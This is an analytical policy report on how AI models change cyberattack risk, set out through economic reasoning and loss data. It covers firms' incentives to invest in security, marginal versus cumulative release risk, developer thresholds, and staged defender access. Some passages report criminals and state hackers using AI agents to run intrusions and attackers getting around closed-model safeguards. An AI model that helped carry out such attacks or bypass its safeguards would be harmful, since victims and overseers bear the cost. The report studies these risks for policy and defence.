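This may be a sensible choice for many firms. The British survey behind GovAI's baseline implies that the average firm loses about £570 a year to its worst incident, or about £1,700 with GovAI's allowance for other incidents. A firm that paid £10,000 a year to prevent all of this would lose money. Many of these firms had noticed attacks, but most had probably not faced a skilled intruder willing to spend days on them.

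Equifax, one of Murphy and Stone's main examples, fits this account badly. A credit bureau holding data on about 148 million Americans was obviously worth attacking, and its rival Experian had a breach of similar size a few years earlier. Years before the 2017 breach, Equifax's own audit had found eight deficiencies in its patching. When a serious flaw became public that March, staff patched it within days, except in one forgotten application on an old system. Attackers broke in through that application in May, and Equifax took 76 days to notice. Two executives had shared responsibility for security and IT, and their teams communicated poorly.

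That looks more like disorganisation than a decision to save money. This matters for forecasting because a firm that weighs costs and benefits will spend more on security as attacks become more likely, but a disorganised firm may not.

The claim that AI makes more organisations worth attacking has held up best. Besides cutting labour costs, AI can shorten the search for victims. Existing tools can scan most IPv4 internet addresses in minutes, and a model can match the results to public records to identify vulnerable organisations. One of the paper's two authors used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, to exploit several serious flaws within hours, working from public descriptions of the flaws and the programs' change histories. Criminals can now download much stronger models.

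AI may also weaken deterrence by making attackers harder to identify. Investigators often identify them by the malware they reuse, the hours they work and other habits. A model that writes new code for each attack and runs all night leaves fewer of these clues. This part of the argument is more speculative, because defenders will also have better monitoring, and the developer of a closed model may keep records of the attacker's requests. Even when attacks are cheap, it is still hard to get money out of a small firm that has little.

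Murphy and Stone cite evidence that companies tend to increase security spending sharply after a successful attack. By then, help may be hard to buy if many other firms need it too. Suppose a country's security specialists can rebuild the systems of 4,000 firms a year, and attacks normally damage 3,000 firms a year. If attacks damage 12,000 firms in one year, clearing those cases would take three years, even if no more arrived. Investment does sometimes start before an attack. Equifax had spent two years on a modernisation plan before its breach, but had missed several of the plan's main goals.

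Losses could also rise a long way before firms had a financial reason to invest in better defences. If AI tripled the average British firm's expected loss to about £5,100, losses across the economy would triple too, but an average firm that spent £10,000 to prevent its loss would still spend more than it saved.

### Protection that arrives without effort

Small firms can argue that they need to do little because someone else patches their software. A shop that keeps its email, accounts and documents with a large cloud provider gets the protection of the provider's security team as part of the price. Murphy and Stone accept that cloud services fix flaws faster than software that customers run themselves. Automatic updates can also work on a huge scale, as Microsoft showed in 2004 when it changed the default update setting in Windows XP.

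This reply holds for organisations that use only standard products, so the slowest to adapt are often not the smallest. A five-person design studio may be safer than a manufacturer with 500 employees, two IT staff, its own servers and a program that a former employee wrote in 2009.

The same distinction determines who benefits from defensive AI. When a software maker uses a model to find flaws, every customer who receives the update benefits. A model could also keep a list of all the systems a company runs, which would probably have revealed Equifax's forgotten application. But networks differ, so each company has to pay to connect such a tool to its own systems and keep it running.

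A small firm that moves to the cloud usually reduces its own risk, though its staff can still make mistakes, such as giving a password to a caller. But if most firms choose the same few providers, a serious failure at one of them will hit many customers together. Chinese state hackers broke into the systems of one major provider, Microsoft, in 2023, and a US government review partly blamed the company's "inadequate" security culture.

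### Differences between sectors

Large technology firms adapt fastest because they write much of their own software and employ people to look for flaws in other people's. Google's Project Zero, one such team, normally gives software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, and says they met its deadline for 96.9% of the flaws it reported. Most other organisations struggle more with installing fixes that already exist. Technology firms also tend to get new models early. Surnow notes that when Anthropic widened access to Mythos to about 200 organisations after two months, most were still multinationals that it considered critical.

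Hospitals have more trouble installing fixes. WannaCry severely disrupted Britain's National Health Service in 2017, although Microsoft had published the patch two months earlier. A hospital can't easily restart a system that doctors are using, and it may need the manufacturer's approval to change a scanner's software. Waiting for an attack before improving security is especially harmful in healthcare. Murphy and Stone cite research on the sector by Kwon and Johnson, who found that voluntary investment before a breach improved security more than investment made in response to one.

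Local governments often run many unrelated services, from tax collection to social care, each with its own software. A council can't close an old benefits system just because it is hard to secure. Outside money can help. The US federal government, for example, gives state and local governments cybersecurity grants that it doesn't offer to private firms.

Utilities may patch slowest of all, because some of their equipment runs continuously for decades. If a plant can install updates only during one planned shutdown a year, and flaws become public evenly through the year, fixes wait six months on average. The median organisation in Verizon's data takes 43 days. Slow patching doesn't always lead to high losses, though. A utility can keep its control equipment off the internet, and an attacker who wants a national blackout has to coordinate attacks on many targets. Surnow expects fewer attacks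 on farming and mining, which are less digital and hold less personal data. Organisations are in most danger if they are slow to adapt, easy to reach and profitable to attack.

### Banks and unequal access

Banks have money, specialists and strict supervisors, but they still have weaknesses. The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the euro area's largest banks, found deficiencies at 92% of lenders in its latest annual review and gave nearly three-quarters poor scores, according to Walker's *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (2026). Supervisors look for weaknesses at banks, while hardly anyone does so at a typical small manufacturer, so these figures don't show that banks are worse defended than other businesses.

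The ECB has demanded investment from banks without waiting for losses. In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, a letter of 7 July to bank chief executives, Buch (2026) gave them until 31 October to submit action plans with named responsibilities, resources and timelines. In the short term, banks had to patch faster and in larger volumes, improve monitoring and check that their technology suppliers were prepared. Longer-term measures included replacing systems that their makers no longer supported. To free up staff, the ECB postponed its annual IT questionnaire from September to the following February. It was assessing the plans by 9 November, according to its *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026). It's too early to say how far the deadline has sped up repair, because submitting a plan is much easier than replacing a 30-year-old payment system.

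The ECB study *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (Wendelborn and colleagues, 2026) examines how AI changes attacks on banks and banks' defences. According to EconoTimes' summary, *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026), the ECB's researchers think AI could put defenders at a disadvantage, at least in the near term. Cheap AI agents make attacks easier to launch, while defenders have to pay for the most advanced models, follow rules on using them and make decisions more slowly because of regulation. Even well-protected banks are at risk if they can't get the best models or depend on a few outside suppliers.

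Their evidence on models is stronger than their evidence on attacks. Chinese models matched Mythos on simpler cyber tests within four months of its April release, though only the most advanced models could do the harder tests. The attack data come from a database of publicly reported incidents that were political or affected critical infrastructure. The database leaves out many ransomware attacks carried out for money, and its inclusion rules broadened in February 2023, which may explain some of the later rise.

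Unequal access has already delayed European banks. In May 2026, large US banks were using Mythos to find and fix scores of weaknesses while euro area banks had no access, according to Aaj TV's *ECB urges banks to brace quickly for AI-assisted cyberattacks*. Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the ECB's supervisory board, told the banks that their lack of access was "not an excuse for inaction". The ESRB says some EU institutions later gained access, but not in every member state, and then lost it because of US export controls. The European Commission planned to publish guidance by the end of the year on how AI developers could give European organisations access, according to the law firm Linklaters (2026).

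A bank shut out in this way can download a similar open-weight model some months later, but criminals can too, so the bank loses the head start. It still benefits when companies with access, such as Microsoft, fix products it uses. Flaws in the bank's own software are the ones it is least likely to find in time.

Cost is a more lasting problem for small banks. The ESRB points out that some expenses, such as licences, staff and dealing with regulators, are largely fixed. If adequate protection costs €2 million a year, that is 0.02% of revenue for a bank with revenue of €10 billion and 2% for one with revenue of €100 million.

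### Why firms spend too little

Even a well-run firm will usually spend less on security than would be best for the economy, because it pays the whole cost and gets only part of the benefit. The rest of the benefit is an externality, which is an effect on others that the decision-maker neither pays for nor is paid for.

Flaws in shared software can go unfixed even when fixing them would save far more than it costs. Suppose 1,000 firms use the same free program, and a hidden flaw in it costs each of them an expected €1,000 a year. Finding and fixing the flaw would cost €50,000 and save the firms €1 million in the first year. No firm will pay for this alone, because it would spend €50,000 to save itself €1,000 a year. Every firm would gain if each paid €50, but any one of them could refuse and still receive the fix.

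Harm to customers creates a similar gap. Suppose a retailer could spend €100,000 on security that would cut its own expected losses by €60,000 and its customers' fraud losses by €90,000. The spending would be worth it for society but not for the retailer. Murphy and Stone list several such harms, including identity theft, break-ins to other accounts where victims had reused a leaked password, and the panic buying of petrol after the Colonial Pipeline attack.

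Some security spending increases the risk to other firms by diverting attackers to them. If a gang can attack only one of two similar firms, it attacks the one with weaker defences. AI could make this diversion less common by enabling gangs to attack both, in which case better defences at one firm would no longer increase the risk to the other.

### What insurance, liability and shared services can correct

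Insurance can give a firm a reason to improve its security before it suffers an attack. An insurer that charges less for two-factor login, or refuses to cover firms without it, makes weak security a yearly expense as well as a distant risk. This works only if the firm buys a policy and the insurer can check the firm's security practices. Insurance also works poorly for attacks that hit many customers at once, because the insurer can't use premiums from unaffected firms to pay the claims. A policy that covers only the firm's own losses gives it no reason to prevent harm to others.

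Liability deals with that harm directly. Murphy and Stone propose letting people sue a company that loses their data if it failed to meet a minimum legal standard of security, which governments could raise over time. They concede that this would work better on large companies than on small ones, which may not know the rules. Bankruptcy also limits what a small firm can pay. A firm with £200,000 in assets can pay at most 4% of the £5 million its carelessness could cost customers.

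Surnow argues that it is unfair to punish a company for suffering an attack if it took reasonable care and its software supplier was at fault. US law is unclear on when suppliers are liable, and SolarWinds, whose software spread a major attack in 2020, was not held liable. Making suppliers pay would put the cost on companies that can fix a flaw for all their customers, though it would probably raise software prices. It would do little to make free programs safer if their volunteer maintainers have no money to pay damages.

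Shared services are the best answer to fixed costs. If 50 small banks split the €2 million cost of protection equally, each would pay €40,000. The ESRB suggests extending existing joint schemes in finance to include advanced AI models. Surnow proposes that AI companies or trusted outsiders scan the networks of small and foreign firms, so that the firms benefit from a restricted model without using it directly. Murphy and Stone want governments to provide or subsidise security audits for small firms. But a shared provider would need access to many networks, so an attacker who broke into it could reach all its clients. Someone at each client would also have to act on what the provider finds. Equifax had its audit's list of eight deficiencies for years before the breach.

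## How much risk to attribute to one release

AI developers can delay a new model or limit who can use it, which can protect organisations that are slow to improve their defences. To decide whether this is worthwhile, developers need to know how much risk the release would add, which depends on what they compare the release with.

A model's marginal risk is the risk it adds to what attackers would pose without it, but "without it" can mean several things. Suppose losses would be $500 billion a year if criminals had no AI, $600 billion with the best model already public, and $630 billion with a new model. Suppose also that a rival plans to release an equally capable model one month later.

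| Comparison | Extra losses attributed to the new model |
|---|---|
| No AI | $130 billion a year |
| The best model already public | $30 billion a year |
| The rival's model, due in a month | $2.5 billion in total |

The right figure depends on who is deciding. A developer acting alone can prevent only the $2.5 billion, because criminals will switch to the rival's model after a month. A government that could delay both models would prevent $30 billion in losses for each year of delay. The $130 billion includes the effect of models already released, so it is more useful for deciding how much to spend on defence than for judging the new release.

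### Ten small steps

Comparing each release only with the one before it can hide a large total increase in losses. If ten releases each add 7% to yearly losses, together they nearly double them (1.07¹⁰ ≈ 1.97). With GovAI's baseline of $500 billion, the first release adds $35 billion a year and the tenth adds $64 billion, so no single release adds $100 billion. But the first three together add $113 billion, and all ten add $484 billion.

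Cumulative risk is the combined risk from a series of releases like this one. It keeps growing only if the effects of each release last. If a new model comes out every three months and defenders need a year to undo each one's effect, only four 7% increases in losses are in force at any time. Losses then level off about 31% above the baseline (1.07⁴ = 1.31), however many models follow. If defenders need two and a half years, ten increases are in force at once.

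### Comparing a release with its rivals

If attackers will soon have an equally good tool, withholding a model protects few people and deprives defenders of its help. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, relies partly on a similar argument. Anthropic reasons that the overall danger depends on what every developer does, so if careful companies pause while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections will set the pace of AI development.

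Because open-weight models soon catch up, GovAI researchers similarly suggest that developers count only the first 6 to 12 months of harm when deciding which abilities require safeguards.

These comparisons can leave some harm attributed to nobody. Suppose two developers release equally capable models on the same day, and losses rise by $60 billion a year. Losses would have been just as high if either developer alone had withheld its model, so the marginal risk of each release is zero. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides the $60 billion by averaging what each developer adds over every possible order of release. Whoever goes first adds $60 billion and the other adds nothing, so each is responsible for $30 billion. This is a reasonable way to share the blame, though neither developer could have prevented any of the losses alone.

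GovAI's time limit leaves a similar gap. If a model's abilities add $35 billion a year in losses for five years, the total is $175 billion, but its developer would count only $17.5 billion to $35 billion. The limit is sensible for deciding whether to put safeguards on one model, but not for estimating what a series of models costs the economy.

Rivals' plans can also change in response to a release. According to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025), OpenAI said it might change its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. Rivals can also train their own models on a new model's answers. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI announced on its *Security* news page that it had disrupted a coordinated campaign to do this. A developer that treats a rival's next model as inevitable may therefore ignore risk that its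 own release helps create.

Anthropic restricts its own use of the argument. If it relies on the argument to go ahead while industry-wide risk is high, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how that comparison affected its decision. It must also describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must both approve. These rules make the argument harder to use carelessly, but they don't require anyone outside Anthropic's governance to agree with it.

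### Adding releases together

Victims bear the total losses regardless of which model caused which part. Judging releases by their combined effect also removes an incentive to split one large improvement into several small ones that each look harmless.

But no single developer controls the total. If a regulator had limited the total for the ten releases to $100 billion, it would have blocked the third release and left the first two available to criminals, even if the third had by far the best safeguards. The total should also subtract the losses that models help defenders prevent. Blocking a model that adds $35 billion in losses from attacks but prevents $40 billion would make the economy less safe.

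Marginal risk is therefore the better guide to whether blocking one model would help. Cumulative risk, which has to be measured from a fixed starting point, is the better guide to whether every developer needs stronger safeguards. For new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic already uses what a team could do with only the best AI models of 2023 as its starting point. If a similar date were set for cyberattacks, the measured risk would include all ten small steps.

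### What developers' thresholds measure

Developers' safety frameworks set thresholds, which are levels of ability or harm at which a model needs more study or stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) lists its members' cyber thresholds as of January. Most are levels of ability, because developers can test abilities more easily than they can predict losses. The two most common concerns are that a model will greatly help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks and that it will carry out whole attacks by itself.

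Few of the thresholds specify whether they cover single events or accumulated harm, so the last column here is an interpretation.

| Developer | Threshold in January 2026 | Single events or accumulated harm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | Removes bottlenecks to carrying out attacks on a larger scale | Includes accumulated harm |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | Finds and exploits zero-days in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets | Mainly severe single attacks |
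| Anthropic | Greatly improves or automates sophisticated, destructive attacks | Mainly single events |
| Google DeepMind | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Could include both, but only for high-impact attacks |
| Meta | Three thresholds, one of which is widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams | The fraud threshold covers accumulated harm |
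| Amazon | Gives a moderately skilled person material help, beyond public tools, in finding valuable new flaws and automating their exploitation | Unclear |

Lukosiute and colleagues also quote OpenAI's concern about "scaling the volume of existing cyberattacks", which supports the broader reading of OpenAI's High threshold. The Frontier Model Forum says developers have not settled how to treat help given to many novice attackers, as opposed to help with one large attack. They also have no agreed definition of "significant" help, so two companies could test the same model and reach different conclusions.

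A threshold set at a fixed level of ability works fairly well for small steps, because a series of improvements will eventually cross it. Under Amazon's threshold, by contrast, a model's help counts only if it goes beyond what is publicly available. Public tools now include strong open-weight models, so a very capable model could stay below the threshold because criminals could already download something similar.

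The Forum suggests comparing new models with a reference model to see whether their abilities have changed materially. If developers replaced the reference model after every release, each of the ten small steps could count as immaterial, even though the later releases would probably differ materially from the original reference model.

Some of these rules have changed since January. The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July has four thresholds: two for different levels of chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage by AI systems, and one for automated research. None is specifically about cyberattacks. Anthropic now uses "catastrophic risk" for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, so an extra $100 billion a year of ordinary cybercrime might not count. Anthropic covers legal definitions, such as the one in California's SB 53, in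 separate documents.

OpenAI's top risk threshold, Critical, has already affected how the company trains and releases models. The *Preparedness Framework* bars OpenAI from releasing a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its Astra model was Critical. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) then described a two-week pause in part of the company's training, prompted by this finding and by the break-in at Hugging Face. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold, and OpenAI released it three days later with stronger safeguards.

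Crossing the threshold thus led to some delay and more protection, but OpenAI did not have to estimate how much the release would add to yearly losses. The framework also has no higher level, so a much stronger successor would get the same label. OpenAI said in August that it would revise the framework to cover safeguards throughout training and release.

### Project Glasswing and Daybreak

Staged access means giving a new model to selected defenders first and to more people later, which can make a sudden rise in risk more gradual.

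The best-documented example is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched with Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. IAPS reports that Anthropic offered $100 million of free model use to the launch partners and more than 40 other organisations, and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The programme grew from about 50 organisations to about 200 in two months. GovAI gives a figure of roughly 150, which may count only those that joined later.

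Anthropic says Mythos Preview found thousands of high- or critical-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. But IAPS notes that major makers of industrial control equipment, such as Siemens and Schneider Electric, did not appear to be taking part in the programme. It also notes that nobody outside the programme could tell how much of the $100 million reached the volunteers who maintain free software.

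The head start lasted a little under five months, counting until the release of the open-weight GLM-5.3. It was shorter against attackers who could bypass the safeguards on closed models, since OpenAI released GPT-5.5 within a month and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June.

In June, US export controls interrupted defenders' access to Anthropic's newer models for almost three weeks. Foreign developers could keep working on their own models during that time. An interruption like this can therefore shorten defenders' head start without making attackers take longer to catch up.

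OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period when AI could give defenders an advantage. OpenAI has a programme for defenders called Daybreak, and it announced "Daybreak for Frontline Defenders" on 3 September, one day before it released Astra. Defenders can't repair much in a day, so Daybreak can provide a useful head start only if they had the model earlier or can use abilities that safeguards block for everyone else.

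### What forecasters expected from safeguards and early access

GovAI's survey on computer worms also asked how two release policies would change the chance of a worm causing more than $10 billion in damage. Respondents compared each policy with the survey's main AI scenario, in which the model is open-weight and has no safeguards.

Under the first policy, developers keep their models closed and train them to refuse harmful requests. Five testers can't find a general way around these safeguards in a week, but ten testers can in two months. Under the second policy, the public gets a model with the same safeguards, while selected defenders (Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three vetted groups of researchers who look for flaws) get unrestricted access for four months. The developer then releases the model's weights without safeguards.

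The median expert and the median superforecaster thought both policies would reduce the risk, but respondents disagreed widely about how much, and some expected only a small effect. Several thought safeguards would mainly stop less skilled attackers, because more sophisticated groups could get around them, or steal the model and sell exploits to others. Respondents also pointed out that a developer can't easily tell criminals from security researchers.

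Their main doubt about early access was that four months might be too short, because defenders have many systems to protect and would have to decide which of many flaws to fix first. Some also argued that releasing the weights afterwards would cancel much of the benefit, since attackers could then use the model to look for new flaws indefinitely.

The survey's result for safeguards probably doesn't apply in late 2026. Respondents had to assume that open-weight models would be no better than the best ones available in August 2024, whereas actual open-weight models are only months behind the frontier. Safeguards on closed models can still delay attackers, but for much less time than the survey's assumption implied.

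The early-access policy is closer to what happened with Glasswing. Anthropic did not release the weights of Mythos Preview, but another company published a similar model after about five months. Glasswing also included far more defenders than the seven organisations in the survey, which might have made it more effective.

### What a head start needs

Early access prevents an attack only if defenders find the flaw, the software's maker ships a fix, and users install it before attackers have the same ability. According to figures GovAI cites from Google's Project Zero, software makers took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it reported in 2021. The median organisation in Verizon's data then takes 43 days to install a fix everywhere. These two steps take 95 days in total, leaving about 25 days of a four-month head start to find the flaw. A flaw found in the third month would probably still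 be unpatched on many systems when the head start ended. Fixes could also take longer than in 2021, because software makers now receive many more reports at once.

Finding more flaws helps little if the later steps are slow. Suppose defenders find 80% of the flaws that attackers would later use, software makers fix 60% of those in time, and 65% of computers install each fix. The head start then removes 31% of the danger (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.65). Finding every flaw would raise this to 39%, but getting 90% of computers to install the fixes would raise it to 43%.

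Installing patches slowly is more dangerous now that models can reverse-engineer them quickly. GovAI cites a test in which Mythos produced working demonstration attacks for 18 of 21 recently disclosed flaws in the core of Windows, the first within 31 minutes of the patch's release. Factories and utilities would be especially exposed. IAPS cites a survey of 150 industrial organisations in which only 15% installed patches at least monthly, and most sectors did so quarterly or less often.

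A developer could widen access to a model only after users have installed a set share of the most important fixes, instead of on a fixed date. This would work best if software makers reported how many of their customers had updated. The developer would still have to plan for a rival releasing a comparable model sooner, so the most dangerous flaws in widely used software should be fixed first.

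## What attacks and losses since 2025 show

Project Glasswing's head start ended in late summer 2026, when anyone could download GLM-5.3. If a shortage of exploits had been holding attackers back, losses should have risen soon afterwards. A sharp shift would make exploited flaws, incidents, ransom payments or insurance claims jump to a new level soon after attackers could use a new model, whereas gradual change would only make them grow faster.

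Suppose a country has 1,000 incidents in April, and the number normally grows by 10 a month. The table compares three possible effects of a model released at the end of April.

| Months after release | No effect | Jump of 300 | Growth of 30 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,010 | 1,310 | 1,030 |
| 3 | 1,030 | 1,330 | 1,090 |
| 15 | 1,150 | 1,450 | 1,450 |

After 15 months, the jump and the faster growth lead to the same monthly number of incidents, but by then the jump has caused 4,500 extra incidents and the faster growth 2,400. The two can be told apart only by using data from the early months.

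The test also needs a date when the jump is expected. Only about 50 organisations could use Mythos Preview in April 2026, so criminals' use of it could hardly have caused a jump that month. The releases of GPT-5.5 in late April and GLM-5.3 in late summer are better candidates. But other strong models came out in June, July, September and November, so almost any jump in the second half of 2026 would have come less than two months after some release. Timing alone therefore can't show which model caused a jump, or whether any did.

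### Exploited flaws and confirmed breaches

Exploitation was already rising quickly before Mythos Preview. In Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report 2026* (2026), the number of serious new flaws with confirmed exploitation roughly doubled in 2025, so another doubling in 2026 would only have continued the trend. The number of exploited flaws in Microsoft's products showed no such rise in 2026. These counts can miss a rise in attacks, though, because they include each flaw once, whether one gang exploits it or 100 do.

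The nearest thing to a reported break in the trend comes from Britain's NCSC, which said in late November that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September, all through known weaknesses. The timing and type of attack fit the release of a strong open-weight model. But the agency gave no figure, so the rise can't be compared with ordinary monthly variation, and investigators were probably looking harder for AI use than a year earlier.

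Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) uses data that end in autumn 2025, so it doesn't cover what happened after April 2026. It includes more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, the most in any edition, but that total can grow simply because the almost one hundred organisations that contribute cases supply more of them. The shares are more useful. Exploited flaws became the most common way in, at 31%, while the misuse of credentials such as passwords fell to 13%.

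Other samples show a different pattern. Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) surveyed 2,158 IT and security leaders whose organisations had suffered ransomware attacks. Exploited flaws caused 18% of cases, down 14 percentage points in a year. In the incidents Rapid7 investigated in 2025, attackers most often got in through a valid account without two-factor login (44%). Each company may be right about its own cases, but together their figures leave it unclear how fast exploitation was growing before April 2026, so it is hard to tell whether the trend has changed since.

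The share of breaches with a "human element" in Verizon's data shows little about how far attackers have automated their work, because the term mostly refers to people on the victim's side, such as an employee who clicks on a fake link. BIS therefore seems to misread the data when it reports, based on a long decline in this share, that a growing share of breaches are fully automated. The human-element share also rose slightly in the latest data, from 60% to 62%.

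### Ransomware victims

The security company Check Point has more recent figures. It counts the victims that ransomware gangs name on leak sites, where they threaten to publish stolen files. *The State of Ransomware in Q3 2025* (Check Point, 2025) gives 520 to 540 victims a month. Figures for the next two quarters come from *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* (Check Point Research, 2026). *Ransomware victim numbers flat as active groups hit record* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports 2,139 victims in the second quarter of 2026, 33% more than a year earlier, which implies about 1,610 in the second quarter of 2025. The latest figures come from *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3* (Davison, 2026).

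| Quarter | Named victims | Change from previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | about 1,610 | |
| Q3 2025 | about 1,590 | −1% |
| Q4 2025 | 2,416 | +52% |
| Q1 2026 | 2,122 | −12% |
| Q2 2026 | 2,139 | +1% |
| Q3 2026 | 2,830 | +32% |

The record number of victims in the quarter after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview is within the usual variation around the trend, although five quarters are too few to measure that variation well. The number barely changed in the quarter of the announcement, then rose by almost a third. There was a larger rise at the end of 2025, months before Mythos Preview. A straight line through the first five quarters predicts about 2,450 victims in the sixth, when the record was set. The actual number was about 380 higher, while the last quarter of 2025 was about 440 above the same line.

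The monthly figures don't fit well with GLM-5.3 having caused the rise in victims. Gangs named 964 victims in July, 1,042 in August and 824 in September. The rise began before the model came out, and the count was lowest in September, the first month when criminals could have made much use of it. But gangs often name victims weeks after breaking in, so victims of September attacks might not be named until October or November.

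A longer series shows steady growth. *The AI cyber threat is already here*, a Financial Times article (Wilson, 2026), cites figures from the security company Orange Cyberdefense, whose researchers tracked roughly 1,500 cyber extortion incidents in 2020 and 7,100 in 2025, an average growth of 36% a year. They counted 7,500 in the first nine months of 2026. At that pace, the year's total would be 10,000, 41% more than in 2025. Growth of 36% would have given about 9,700, so the growth rate has hardly changed, although yearly totals can hide a jump late in the year.

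Ransomware counts vary widely between trackers. Comparitech, a consumer research site, counted 2,627 attacks in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026). Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) lists 6,256 victims for the first half of the year, about 47% more than Check Point's 4,261. Switching trackers partway through a time series would therefore create a false jump or drop.

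Leak sites have another bias, because gangs mostly name victims who haven't paid. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that fewer victims were paying in the third quarter of 2026. Suppose gangs attack 100 firms and name every one that doesn't pay. If the share that pay falls from 40% to 30%, the number of named victims rises from 60 to 70, or by 17%, with no increase in attacks. Gangs also sometimes claim attacks that never happened.

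### Ransom payments and the cost of recovery

Estimates differ on whether the typical ransom payment is rising. The figures below are medians, so half of the payments were larger and half were smaller.

| Source | Period | Median payment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | Year to autumn 2025 | $139,875 | Down 7% |
| Sophos | 12 months before its 2026 survey | $769,000 | Down by almost a quarter |
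| Chainalysis | 2025 | Nearly $60,000 | Up 368% |
| Check Point | Q3 2026 | $400,000 | Up 167% in a quarter |

The Sophos figure comes from the company's *State of Ransomware Report 2026*, and the Chainalysis figure from Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. Chainalysis traces payments through cryptocurrency records, which probably include payments from many small victims that a survey of IT leaders would miss.

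Check Point reported that the average ransom payment fell by 45% to just over $1 million while the median rose, which can happen when there are fewer very large payments. If the number of paying victims had grown by 32%, as the number of named victims did, total payments would still have fallen by 27% (1.32 × 0.55 ≈ 0.73). The gangs' income can therefore fall even when the number of victims reaches a record.

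Chainalysis's first estimate of total ransom payments in 2025 was $820 million, about 1% more than its first estimate for 2024, $813 million. It has since raised the 2024 figure to $892 million after identifying more of the gangs' payment addresses, and the 2025 estimate is 8% below that revised figure. Comparing an early estimate for 2026 with a revised figure for 2025 will be misleading in the same way.

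Ransom payment totals also leave out most of the damage. The Record reported that the 2025 ransomware attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover caused more than $2.5 billion in economic damage. That is three times the total ransom payments Chainalysis had found for that year. Costs per victim seem to be rising even where ransoms are falling. Sophos found higher recovery costs, and Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) gives a record average of $4.99 million per breach, up 12% in a year.

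### Fraud reported to the FBI

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records $20.9 billion in reported losses, 26% more than in 2024. Losses grew by 21% to 64% a year over the previous four years, so the 2025 increase is in line with the recent trend. The report has no data from after April 2026.

For the first time, the FBI also counted complaints that mentioned AI. These 22,364 complaints involved losses of $893 million, or 4% of all losses. Even if all of those losses happened because of AI, they would explain only about a fifth of the $4.3 billion rise since 2024. AI's real contribution could be larger, because many victims can't tell whether a message or voice was AI-generated. The FBI accepts that its figure may be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

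The average loss in an AI-related complaint was about $40,000, twice the overall average. Investment scams account for 71% of the AI-related losses, and they are expensive with or without AI, averaging about $118,500 per complaint. The higher average for AI-related complaints therefore doesn't mean that AI doubles what a fraudster can steal.

Ransomware accounts for $32 million of the FBI's total, about 4% of the payments that Chainalysis traced worldwide. The FBI says its ransomware figure excludes cases reported directly to field offices and usually omits lost business and repairs, and that some victims don't report their losses. A large rise in ransomware damage could therefore leave the FBI's total almost unchanged.

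### What insurance claims could add

Insurance claims suit this test better than leak sites do, because an insurer knows how many firms it covers and can calculate the share that suffer an attack. Even so, a rise in attacks can take months to detect. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 policies and normally receives 500 claims a year, or about 42 a month. The monthly count would often vary by six or seven by chance. A 20% rise would add about eight claims a month, which is hard to distinguish from chance in any one month. Over six months, it would add about 50 claims, roughly three times the typical random variation for that period.

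Claims from insured firms may also understate the change, since insurers often require two-factor login and other protections that the slowest organisations lack. Premiums are a weaker guide than claims because insurers usually change them only at renewal, and competition can push them down while losses are rising.

### Attacks in which AI use is documented

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Chinese state hackers had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. The AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and the hackers broke into a small number of them. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), an Anthropic study, says the victims included government and critical infrastructure organisations in several countries. The hackers used 30 techniques from the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, fewer than some users whom Anthropic rated low-risk. Their advantage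 was a system that let Claude carry out a series of steps and decide what to do next. This worked on real targets with a model much weaker than those of late 2026, but spying of this kind adds little to recorded losses.

Guru and colleagues also studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share they rated medium-risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain part of the rise. Most users wanted help preparing attacks, with 69% developing tools such as malware. Only 6.5% used Claude to move between machines in a victim's network. The sample includes only accounts with enough detail to classify. These data are evidence that risk was rising before Mythos Preview, but they can't show whether the trend changed afterwards.

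Verizon's findings suggest that attackers mainly used AI to do familiar things. Fewer than 2.5% of AI-assisted malware cases involved techniques with at most one known precedent. Using AI this way would make attacks cheaper and more frequent. However, Anthropic supplied some of Verizon's results on AI, so the two studies don't independently confirm each other.

Insurance Journal reports a more worrying case, the first known of its kind. On 11 May 2026, Google announced that it had caught a major cybercrime group that had used AI to find a zero-day and was planning to exploit it on a large scale. Mythos Preview was still restricted, so the group probably used another model. The case is direct evidence that AI can remove a bottleneck for criminals, but a single case doesn't show how often this happens.

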